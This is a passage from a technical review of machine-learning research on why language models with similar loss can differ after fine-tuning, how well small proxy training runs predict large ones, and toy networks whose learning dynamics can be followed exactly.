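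1. At each step, the algorithm sees only a small batch of text, so its adjustment differs from the one that all the text would suggest.
2. This noise continues even at the lowest possible loss. The next word is rarely certain, so every batch contains words that the model considered unlikely, and the algorithm keeps reacting to them.
3. The noise knocks the weights away from the set of best solutions, and the slope of the loss pulls them back. The knocks are larger where the loss curves more steeply.
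4. The knocks and the pulls do not quite cancel. What is left over is a slow drift along the set of equally good solutions, towards those with a smaller trace.

Liu and colleagues prove this for the simplest training algorithm, when each step changes the model very slightly. Their experiments used a more complicated algorithm, AdamW, so the proof supports their explanation but does not fully cover it.

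The researchers explain why a flat solution should be better at new tasks, but only for a toy case. A one-layer transformer has to fill in a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do so by counting, which takes two units, or by combining many random features whose contributions mostly cancel out. Both methods are always right, but the second depends on a delicate balance between many units, so small changes to the weights upset it, which makes its solution sharp. The new task is to measure the imbalance in sequences that need not balance. The researchers prove that a new output layer on top of the flattest solution will, with high probability, learn this task perfectly from a modest number of examples.

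Du and colleagues object that all this applies only to models near the lowest possible loss, and large language models are far from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching this point on large natural datasets is currently too demanding. The objection limits what their theory can explain, but models with higher losses may still have such differences.

### Lower loss, worse results after fine-tuning

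More recent experiments found similar differences in models trained on ordinary text. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step to stop the weights from growing without limit. Its usual value is 0.1. They trained groups of models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, in which the models within each group differed only in weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. They call a model's ability to learn from such further training its plasticity.

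The models in one group had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The usual weight decay gave the lowest loss, 2.6088, while a weight decay of 0.3 gave 2.6208 and 1.0 gave 2.7064. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss, and the model with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. In four of the five groups, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss.

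Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, but each group had at most ten models, too few to estimate precisely how closely the two are related. The two best values were the same in the largest models, with 4 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues warn that lower loss may matter more than plasticity in very large or very long runs. Even their longest runs were short by commercial standards. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

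Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied weight decay and saw no effect, but they compared only 0.1 with 0.033 and did not fine-tune the models, so their results don't directly conflict with these. Han and colleagues also found that linear classifiers could more easily identify the sentiment or topic of a text from the internal activity of models with higher weight decay. The same kind of difference separated Liu and colleagues' ordinary model from the look-up table.

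The length of training can have a similar effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did better on every test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion.

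This result is more striking than a difference between models with equal losses, because the checkpoint with the lower loss performed worse after fine-tuning. However, all the checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate was still falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of training. To remove this problem, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. The effect appeared again on several tasks, even when they chose the best learning rate for each fine-tuning run.

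Longer training had made the models more fragile. The researchers added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and the longer a model had trained, the more damage the noise did. They explain this with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, the strongest first. Learning a feature of strength *s* lowers the loss by *s*<sup>2</sup>, but it also gives the noise something new to damage. For a network with *d* inputs and noise of variance *γ*<sup>2</sup>, the net effect on the loss of the disturbed network is at least

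(2*dγ*<sup>2</sup> − *s*) *s*

This is positive when *s* is smaller than 2*dγ*<sup>2</sup>, which means that the disturbed network gets worse. Later features are weaker, so with enough training the network learns features that make its disturbed version worse.

This appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that further training makes solutions flatter. A likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues' models had almost nothing left to learn, so only the slow drift towards flatness remained, while Springer and colleagues' models were still learning weak features. If so, predicting whether a longer-trained model is flatter or sharper requires knowing how close it is to its lowest possible loss.

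Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per parameter. If the effect depends on that ratio, which the study does not establish, it would begin at about 17.5 trillion tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model.

More pre-training can also help in ways that tests of the pre-trained model miss. In *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, tested with a few examples in the prompt, made no progress on three datasets throughout pre-training. One of them was MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the BERT studies. Yet Sun and Dredze report that continued pre-training brought improvements that appeared only after fine-tuning. An early and a late checkpoint would have looked equal on such a test. Here the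 loss would probably have been a better guide than the test scores, since it normally keeps falling during pre-training.

### Exact recall with and without attention

A difference in architecture could produce unequal abilities without any fine-tuning. The induction mechanism, for instance, needs a searchable record of earlier tokens. A transformer keeps a separate record for every token in its context window. A recurrent or state-space model such as Mamba keeps only a fixed-size running summary, so it must select what to retain before it processes the later text that determines which details are needed.

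This sets a limit on exact copying. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so a summary of 100,000 bits can hold at most about 6,400 such tokens, however well the model is trained. In practice the limit would be lower, because the model also needs the summary for other things. A transformer's store of records grows with the text, so it does not face the same limit until the text exceeds its maximum length, though it may not have learned to use those records.

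A large difference in recall may barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 500 can be predicted only by looking up a distant passage. If a transformer gives these tokens a probability of 0.9 and a recurrent model gives them 0.01, the recurrent model's loss is about 4.5 higher on each of them, but only 0.009 higher when averaged over all the text. That is less than the gap between Han and colleagues' two best models before fine-tuning, and the recurrent model could cancel it by being slightly better at predicting common words. The two models would then have equal losses, even though the recurrent model would almost always fail at lookups that the transformer does easily.

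Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Mamba could not have revealed such a difference, because its nine tests use short questions about common sense, science and general knowledge, which a running summary can easily hold. Researchers could test for the difference directly by giving both models a long list of random names and numbers and asking for one of the numbers, or by having them repeat a random string. They would also need to vary the length, since two models that recall 50 items equally well can differ greatly at 5,000.

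### What each side measured

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Du, Mayilvahanan and Lourie, with their colleagues, held the data fixed and tested the pre-trained models as they were. Liu, Han and Springer, with theirs, either trained the whole model further or trained a classifier on top of it. Springer and colleagues provide the best test of this explanation because they measured the same checkpoints both ways. The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, as the common curves predict, but worse afterwards.

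The explanation is incomplete, because pre-trained models with similar losses can also differ when tested directly. OLMo 3 32B's score on a test of sums collapsed and then recovered, although its loss probably changed very little. Zhao and colleagues' partly reset models split into clusters on MMLU questions but not on the training text. These differences arose without different data or later fine-tuning. They appeared on inputs that made up a small part of the training text or that involved an unusual choice between two ways of answering.

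The recall example shows why models can differ greatly on such inputs while their average losses barely differ. If a kind of input makes up a share *s* of the tokens, and two models are equally good at everything else, a difference of *δ* in average loss corresponds to a difference of *δ*/*s* on that input. With *δ* = 0.01 and *s* = 1/1,000, the difference is 10, so one model could assign the correct token a probability near 1 while the other assigns it less than one in 20,000. Common tests of general knowledge and reading depend on skills that affect much of the text, so models can hardly have equal losses and very different levels of those skills, at least if they learned from the same data in the same order.

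Du and colleagues varied only model size and the amount of training, while Han and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times its usual value. Models trained with such unusual settings might depart from the common curve even without fine-tuning. Researchers could check this by choosing pairs of Han and colleagues' models with equal losses and testing each pair with prompts alone, on rare inputs such as long look-ups, and after the same small amount of fine-tuning. Repeating these tests at earlier checkpoints would show how soon the differences in plasticity arise, which none of these weight decay experiments measured.

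## Small trial runs as a guide to large ones

Developers who cannot afford to test every training recipe at full size use proxy runs instead. They train a small model with each recipe, compare the losses or test scores, and use the best recipe for the large run. This works if the recipes keep their ranking as the models grow. A near-tie between proxy runs is harder to interpret, because the recipes may be about equally good or may differ only at larger sizes.

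### How often the small ranking holds

Magnusson and colleagues built the DataDecide models to measure how well small training runs predict which datasets will work better for larger models. For each of 25 datasets, they trained 1-billion-parameter models from three random seeds and averaged their scores on ten multiple-choice tests. They then checked whether the better dataset in each pair also scored higher with smaller models. Guessing would be right for half of the 300 pairs. Scores from 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% as much computation to train, gave the right answer for about 80%, or 240 pairs.

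That figure covers pairs with a wide gap as well as pairs that are almost tied. If scores at both sizes follow bell curves, ranking 80% of pairs correctly implies a correlation of about 0.81 between small-scale and large-scale scores. Two datasets that tied exactly in the small runs would then typically end up 59% as far apart in the large runs as two datasets picked at random, though seed noise would account for part of that gap. A large later difference is therefore less likely after a tie, but still quite possible.

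Reliability varied greatly between tests. Small models could rank the datasets on easy science questions with about 100,000 times less computation than the target models used. Ranking them on HellaSwag took far more. On BoolQ, the only models that ranked them better than chance were partly trained models of the target size. Magnusson and colleagues trace these differences to how widely the datasets' scores spread and how much a score varies between seeds. If one dataset is truly 1 point better than another and seed noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run of each will rank them correctly 76% of the time. Halving the noise raises this to 92%.

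A finer measure can improve these odds. The researchers tried replacing the small models' accuracy with the average probability the models gave to the correct answer. This raised the share of correct choices from about chance to 80% on two code-writing tests that were too hard for the small models to pass, but it did not help on two mathematics tests.

The total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, often worked just as well. This is surprising, since giving probability to a wrong option can lower a model's score. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high total may mean the dataset contained more text on the subject. As the small models approached the target size, accuracy and other measures that count wrong options against a model became the better guides.

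The researchers also tested eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes, using scaling laws (formulas for how loss or scores change with scale). None chose datasets better than ranking them at one small size with the same amount of computation. In principle, extrapolation can predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size cannot. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers could not easily tell real crossings from noise, and the 80% success rate suggests that real ones were fairly uncommon among these datasets.

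### Recipes that tie while small

A crossing is only one way for small runs to mislead. Two recipes can also have nearly the same loss across a range of small sizes and then separate. Suppose that the losses of two invented recipes depend on the number of parameters *n*, in millions, as follows:

loss of A = 2.0 + 2.0 *n*<sup>−0.30</sup>

loss of B = 1.8 + 2.137 *n*<sup>−0.25</sup>

The first number in each formula is the floor, the loss that remains however large the model becomes.

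| Parameters | Loss of A | Loss of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 3.438 | 3.424 | 0.015 |
| 10 million | 3.002 | 3.002 | 0.001 |
| 30 million | 2.721 | 2.713 | 0.008 |
| 100 million | 2.502 | 2.476 | 0.027 |
| 1 billion | 2.252 | 2.180 | 0.072 |
| 10 billion | 2.126 | 2.014 | 0.112 |

For models with 3 to 30 million parameters, the difference in loss between recipes A and B never exceeds 0.015. At 10 billion parameters it is 0.112, and recipe B could match the loss of A's 10-billion-parameter model with only about 1.8 billion parameters.

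At 10 million parameters, the two recipes' curves also have the same slope, so comparing how fast they improve would not help a developer. Recipe A has less left to gain but is gaining it faster, and the two effects cancel. The curves differ only in how quickly their improvement slows. To detect this with models of 3 to 30 million parameters, the developer would have to tune both recipes well and measure losses to within a few thousandths.

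Raising B's coefficient in the example slightly, from 2.137 to 2.15, reverses the ranking at 10 million parameters, where A is now better by 0.007. A developer who tested only that size would choose A, which is still about 0.11 worse than B at 10 billion.

### Training settings as a confounder

Real proxy runs rarely have such clean curves, because their results also depend on training settings. Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset at a given size. But different datasets suit different settings, and a developer would normally tune the settings of a large run to the chosen dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore compare datasets by how well large models perform when the settings are tuned separately for each dataset. They completed more than 20,000 training runs with 23 datasets and models of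 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

A small change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two training datasets. Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. At the lower of two ordinary learning rates, the original gave a better loss and better test scores, but at the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

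They explain the reversal by looking at a single step of training. If *η* is the learning rate, the step lowers the loss on a separate validation text by about

*ηa* − ½ *η*<sup>2</sup>*b*

where *a* measures how well the step's direction agrees with the direction that would most improve the validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply that loss curves along the way. At a very low rate only *a* matters, but at a higher rate *b* can outweigh it. For example, let *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 20 for dataset 1, and *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 10 for dataset 2. At a rate of 0.01, dataset 1 lowers the loss by 0.0090 and dataset 2 by 0.0075. At 0.05, dataset 1 lowers it by 0.0250 and dataset 2 by 0.0275.

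Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models at learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. At standard rates, the rank correlation between the small models and the tuned large ones was below 0.75. At rates under 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a rank correlation of 0.75 means the small models put about 78% of dataset pairs in the right order, close to the DataDecide result, and 0.92 means about 88%. For datasets that tie in the small runs, the typical gap in the large runs would fall from 64% to 38% of the gap between two random datasets.

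The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but not why the ranking at a very low rate should be the correct one. In the example, the best possible step lowers the loss by *a*<sup>2</sup>/2*b*, which is 0.025 for dataset 1 and 0.032 for dataset 2. A very low rate would favour dataset 1, even though dataset 2 is better after tuning. The support for low rates comes from the experiments and from a proof for a much simpler kind of model in which only the last layer learns.

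The experiments may also have favoured the method. At very low learning rates, a dataset's rank mostly reflects its similarity to the validation text. In these experiments that text came from the Pile, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures of parts of the Pile. However, rankings based on ordinary test scores also became more reliable.

Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning causes similar trouble when researchers compare model designs on the same data, and that it affects the smallest models most. They trained models with randomly chosen settings. Of those with 4 million parameters, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one that good at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

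Even a setting within that margin may not be good enough to compare two close recipes. If a token averages four and a half characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 per token in natural logarithms, nearly three times the gap between recipes A and B at 10 billion parameters.

This explains why no scaling law was visible with four settings at each size, and why finding an accurate one took 256. Such a search is practical at very small sizes. When data grows in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much computation as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at 4 million parameters takes about 0.4% of the computation of the large run.

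### Learning-rate schedules and crossing curves

The learning rate usually rises briefly at the start of a run and then falls towards zero, and the timing of this fall can make the loss curves of two runs cross. While the rate is high, each batch of text causes large, noisy changes to the weights, which keep the loss higher than it could otherwise be. As the rate falls, these changes become smaller and the loss drops.

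Suppose this extra loss is 0.10 at the peak learning rate and shrinks in proportion to the rate. One run uses a schedule that ends at 50 billion tokens, where its loss is 2.60. Another uses a schedule twice as long. At 50 billion tokens, the second run's loss would be 2.58 without the extra noise, but its learning rate is still half the peak, which adds 0.05 and brings the measured loss to 2.63. By 100 billion tokens its loss has fallen to 2.45, while the first run, continued at a learning rate near zero, has improved only to 2.59. Someone who compared the two runs at 50 billion tokens would have picked the one that ended up worse.

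Comparisons are safer when all the runs follow the same learning-rate schedule. Magnusson and colleagues found that partly trained models were as useful for choosing datasets as fully trained models that had used the same amount of computation. But they extrapolated the loss only from the end of each run, because the schedule distorts earlier points. Lourie and colleagues cut the squared error of their forecasts for a larger model by 98% by letting the learning rate decay before measuring the loss.

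In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen proposes an extreme case, training very large models on small datasets with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. Under this proposal, which nobody has tested, the models would perform poorly until late in training and then generalise much better than current ones.

### A measure for skills that small models lack

Even well-tuned small runs cannot guide large ones if the small models' test scores contain almost no information. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. As training continued, the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters fluctuated and tended to fall, while larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. To someone looking only at the small model's accuracy, more training would have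 seemed harmful.

Their alternative, rBridge, uses a leading model's written reasoning as the reference text. The researchers measure the small model's loss on each token of this text and multiply it by a weight based on the leading model's confidence in that token. The weights are meant to emphasise essential steps, such as an arithmetic operation, over line breaks and numbering. Confidence is only a rough guide to importance, since it can also be high for routine wording, but leaving out the weights made the predictions worse.

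Koh and colleagues ranked the 25 DataDecide datasets using models of 4 to 98 million parameters and compared the rankings with those from models of about 1.2 billion. Their measure ordered up to 80.8% of pairs correctly, and other measures needed at least 100 times as much computation to do as well. The experiment provides little evidence about difficult reasoning because it used questions about science and common sense. The researchers left out MATH500 because even the 1.2-billion-parameter models' scores on it were too noisy.

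They did include harder problems when predicting models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. They followed models trained on one dataset, at 15 stages between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion tokens, and related the small model's result to the large model's score at the same stage. The average error was 1.3 to 1.5 points. Both models improve as they see more text, so their scores should be related even if the small model is useless for choosing between recipes. The closest they came to testing such a choice was applying the formula fitted to the original dataset to one other dataset, with a target model of 7 billion parameters. Those predictions were also accurate.

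### Can small runs show that their results will transfer?

All these methods assume that the relationship between small and large models holds beyond the sizes tested. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that proxy runs alone cannot establish this. A controlled comparison can show that a change of recipe improves small models, but researchers have to test larger models to find out whether it improves them too. The paper acknowledges successes, including one in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. It also points out that small models cannot, by definition, reveal an ability that appears only above a certain size.

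Lourie and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose testing each assumption: whether the search has found good settings, whether larger models are easier to tune, whether models with equal loss still score alike, and whether a scaling law predicts the loss at a somewhat larger size. A failed test indicates a problem with the settings, the design or the code.

The researchers' own results show that passing these tests does not make distant forecasts reliable. They fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged further from it, because the samples gave very different estimates of the floor. In the example of recipes A and B, the floors of 2.0 and 1.8 account for most of the difference at large sizes, but they can't be measured directly in the small runs.

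The same uncertainty affected their main case study, on whether a transformer's normalisation layers should come before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They fitted scaling laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. The curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design could have its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same floor. Both fits predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the check did not show which was right.

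Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had tested. Most developers had already reached the same conclusion after nearly three years of research. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made before anyone knew the answer.

König and colleagues are right that small runs cannot guarantee transfer, but a check at an intermediate size can be very useful. The gap between recipes A and B grows from 0.008 at 30 million parameters to 0.027 at 100 million and 0.072 at 1 billion. If data grows with model size, a run at 1 billion parameters uses about 1% of the compute of a run at 10 billion, and one at 100 million uses 0.01%. A developer who tested both recipes at these sizes would see the gap widening long before the full run, but would not detect a change that begins above the largest size tested.

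### Architectures that change places

Rankings of architectures can change with scale too. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten designs at several sizes, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, in an early study titled *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. One was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced by combining attention with operations on neighbouring tokens. The researchers pre-trained the models on web text, then fine-tuned them on language tasks, including the SuperGLUE collection.

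| Size (parameters, ordinary / Evolved) | Loss, ordinary | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, ordinary | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 / 19 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60 / 79 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (223 / 218 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (738 million / 1.0 billion) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.9 / 2.2 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

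At the two smallest sizes, the designs were nearly tied in loss and the Evolved Transformer was slightly better on SuperGLUE. At the largest size, it was 3.2 points behind. It had fewer parameters, which may explain some of that gap, although it used slightly more computation to process a text.

Some of the small comparisons held at larger sizes. The Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, was already far behind at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.88, and it stayed behind. Another variant, with a more flexible output layer, had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer at all five sizes. But individual results can be erratic. A variant with a different type of unit in its layers trailed the ordinary transformer by 4 points on SuperGLUE at the large size, then led by 1.4 at XL. With so few runs, it is hard to tell which of the smaller changes in rank are real.

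Random variation can also hide a consistent difference between designs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that noise often dominates comparisons of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a scale typical of university research. It instead trains small models on artificial tasks, each isolating a skill that ordinary text seldom requires, such as combining several facts. On these tasks, models with fewer than 100 million parameters showed clear differences between designs that had nearly tied in ordinary runs.

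The artificial tasks suggested that many designs would benefit from Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens. If *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents token *t* inside the model, a Canon layer changes it to

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> + *w*<sub>0</sub>*h*<sub>*t*</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−3</sub>

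where the model learns the weights *w*, with a separate set for each number in the list. An ordinary transformer has to use attention even to find out which token came just before.

In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested the prediction with 64 training runs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 or 2 trillion tokens. For each of four combinations of model size and training length, he trained transformers with and without Canon layers at two learning rates. In all four, the worse Canon model had a higher average score on 13 tests than the better ordinary model. If the designs were equally good and the runs independent, this would happen about once in 1,300 times.

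The advantage did not grow with model size. With 1 trillion training tokens, it was 1.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.5 at 3 billion and 0.8 at 8 billion. This looks more like a steady difference that noise had obscured in the shorter runs than like recipes A and B, whose curves separate. The larger experiments also used better training data than the earlier ones, so the extra tokens may not be the only reason the difference became visible.

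Artificial tasks predicted a result that ordinary runs had not shown, at 100 to 1,000 times lower cost per run. But Canon layers were developed using these same tasks, and the series has tested only a few designs at large scale. Nobody has measured how often results on such tasks correctly predict which of two designs is better, as Magnusson and colleagues did for datasets.

Average scores in the large runs also hid differences between models. Some designs that keep a running summary of the text matched or beat the transformers on the 13-test average once they had Canon layers. Yet at every size they were less reliable than the transformers at finding a person's birth year in a text of 500 tokens. A running summary should be able to hold the details of a text that short, so these models had probably not learned which ones to keep.

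Allen-Zhu also asked a question that required two such steps, finding that one person was born in the same year as another and then looking up that year. Guessing among the three possible answers was right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% when there was no other text, but most of this advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of background. No other model clearly beat guessing. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, and on this skill the runs could neither confirm nor refute the ranking from the small artificial tasks.

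## Toy networks whose learning can be followed exactly

Besides ranking designs, artificial tasks can show how networks learn. When the network and its task are simple enough, researchers can calculate how learning will proceed, or work out which algorithm the network learned and trace it back through training. These toy networks help explain why two models can learn similarly at first and then diverge, and how a network can make progress while its scores stay flat.

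### Learning curves in linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the full learning curve of a linear network with two layers of weights, in which each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. The network receives an item and has to list its properties. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same researchers, gives an example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The data contain several patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. One separates animals, which can move, from plants, which have roots. Weaker patterns separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. The strength of a pattern, *s*, measures how much of the data it accounts for.

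In the simplest case, each pattern depends on one weight in the first layer, *v*, and one in the second, *w*. Their product, *u* = *vw*, measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and learning is complete when *u* = *s*. Training changes *v* in proportion to *w* times the remaining error, *s* − *u*, and changes *w* in proportion to *v* times the same error. If the two weights start equal, then

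*T* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where *T* is a time constant that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. Learning is slow at first because *u* is tiny, and slow at the end because little error remains, so the curve is S-shaped. From a starting value *a*, the network reaches half the pattern's strength at

*t* = (*T*/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a* − 1)

With *a* = 0.001, this happens at about 1.04*T* for a pattern of strength 4, 3.45*T* for strength 1 and 6.21*T* for strength 0.5.

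Suppose that two datasets, X and Y, share a pattern of strength 4. Their second patterns have strengths of 1 in X and 0.5 in Y. The formula gives these values of *u*:

| Time | Shared pattern | Second pattern in X | Second pattern in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1*T* | 1.71 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 2*T* | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4*T* | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 8*T* | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

By 2*T*, the squared error has fallen by 16.09 on X and 16.00 on Y, so both networks seem to have learned the same thing at the same speed. By 4*T*, however, one has mostly learned its second pattern and the other has barely started. In this example, the remaining error would reveal the difference, because a linear network can reduce it to zero. With a language model, as with recipes A and B, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so an observer cannot tell how much of the remaining loss further training could remove.

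The weights contain an earlier sign of the rise. While *u* is small, it grows about 7.4-fold every *T* for X's second pattern and 2.7-fold for Y's. An observer who measured *u* twice during this period could calculate *s* and predict when the rise would come. But the observer would first have to know the pattern to know which combination of weights to measure.

Chance differences in the starting weights also affect the timing of learning more for weak patterns. A starting value ten times smaller delays the halfway point by about 0.29*T* for a pattern of strength 4 and by 2.3*T* for one of strength 0.5. Two runs with different seeds could therefore learn the strong pattern at nearly the same time but the weak one at quite different times.

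This staged learning depends on having two layers. A network with a single layer of weights can compute everything that the two-layer linear network can, but Saxe and colleagues show that it learns each pattern along the curve *s*(1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>), so it reaches half of every pattern's strength at the same time, 0.69*T*. If single-layer networks were trained on datasets X and Y, the difference between the second patterns would show up from the start. How long two models stay alike therefore depends on their architecture as well as their data.

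The exact curves assume uncorrelated inputs, small starting weights and a low learning rate. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks with random starting weights and networks with nonlinear units, and the formula approximated both reasonably well. But they tested only one artificial dataset, and they expected the result for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

### Simple statistics come first

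An experiment with photographs produced a similar result to the example of datasets X and Y. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and three artificial imitations of it. The crudest kept only the average image of each class and how pairs of pixel values vary together. The other two came from image generators and preserved progressively more detail. The researchers trained the same network on each of the four datasets, from the same starting weights, and tested it on real photographs.

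The network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. With the two better imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Equal accuracy at step 2,000 therefore ruled out training on either of the two cruder imitations, but at step 50 it did not rule out even the crudest, which had none of the photographs' finer structure. Of the two better imitations, the one that matched for longer also led to higher final accuracy. A lasting match may therefore be more informative than one seen only at the start, though three imitations of a single dataset are too few to establish a general rule.

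Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted each image's pixel values to match those typical of another class. A photograph of a Pekinese dog adjusted towards the goldfish class still clearly shows a dog, but its fur is redder. Between roughly training steps 16 and 4,096, the networks tended to assign the altered images to the class whose pixel values they had been given. Later the networks relied more on finer structure and stopped making this mistake.

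Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies play the same mathematical role in text as these simple statistics do in images. They also tested Pythia models on artificial text generated from unigram and bigram frequencies. The loss first fell and then rose, as it had in the image networks, which is consistent with the early phases seen in ordinary language models. It fell again later, as the models learned to infer the frequencies from the text in their context. The two falls had different causes, but an observer could not tell them apart from a low loss at a single checkpoint.

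This learning can also stall between stages. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) trained two-layer networks to tell apart two artificial classes that differed in their averages, in how pairs of inputs varied together, and in a more complex statistic. The networks learned these differences in that order, with long plateaus in between. Two such networks could be on the same plateau even if only one was trained on data containing the complex difference.

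*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first rather than favouring simple ones as such, and that in natural data the most frequent patterns are often also the simplest. If so, changing how often a skill appears in the data could change when a model learns it, even if the skill's complexity stays the same.

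### Hidden progress on parity

On some tasks, partial knowledge does not improve the score. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied one called sparse parity. The input is a string of *n* bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of *k* of them. The network has to learn which *k*. With 50 bits and a product of three, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that used only two of the three correct bits would still score at chance, because the third reverses the answer half the time.

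Most of the network designs the researchers tried stayed near chance for a long time and then improved rapidly. For one idealised network and *k* of at least 3, they prove that the error stays at 49% or higher for almost all of the training before success. They first considered whether the training algorithm was searching at random until it found the right bits. A random search would be most likely to succeed on its first step, so some runs would succeed early. They ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.

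Each training step slightly favours the bits that determine the label. Consider a single unit that takes a weighted sum of five bits, with every weight starting at 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The label is the product of two of the bits, and the loss rewards outputs that agree with its sign. Averaged over all 32 possible inputs, the first step raises the weights on the two relevant bits by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate. A single unit cannot compute the product, but after one step its weights are already higher on the relevant bits. With longer strings, this difference shrinks, and the randomness of small batches can easily hide it. Over many steps, however, the useful changes add up while the random ones partly cancel.

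To track this progress, the researchers measured the largest change in any weight since the start:

progress(*t*) = max over all weights of |*w*(*t*) − *w*(0)|

This measure rose gradually while the loss and accuracy stayed flat. Because weights also move when a network has nothing to learn, the researchers trained another network on noise for comparison, and its curve looked different. Unlike *u* in the linear network, this measure can be computed without knowing the solution, but interpreting it requires the comparison run.

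On parity, a network's random starting weights largely determined when it succeeded, although every network performed at chance level before training. Runs that began with the same weights but saw different random examples had similar loss curves, while runs with different starting weights succeeded at very different times. Comparing runs in this way could show when chance decides whether a language model gains an ability. In the HANS results, most of the variation arose during fine-tuning instead.

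Widening the networks shortened the time to success, but extra units hardly helped once the networks were large. If every unit searched separately for the answer, doubling the number of units would roughly halve that time. This is a reason to be cautious about Baherwani and colleagues' suggestion that attention heads search separately for useful patterns, although parity networks and attention heads may work differently.

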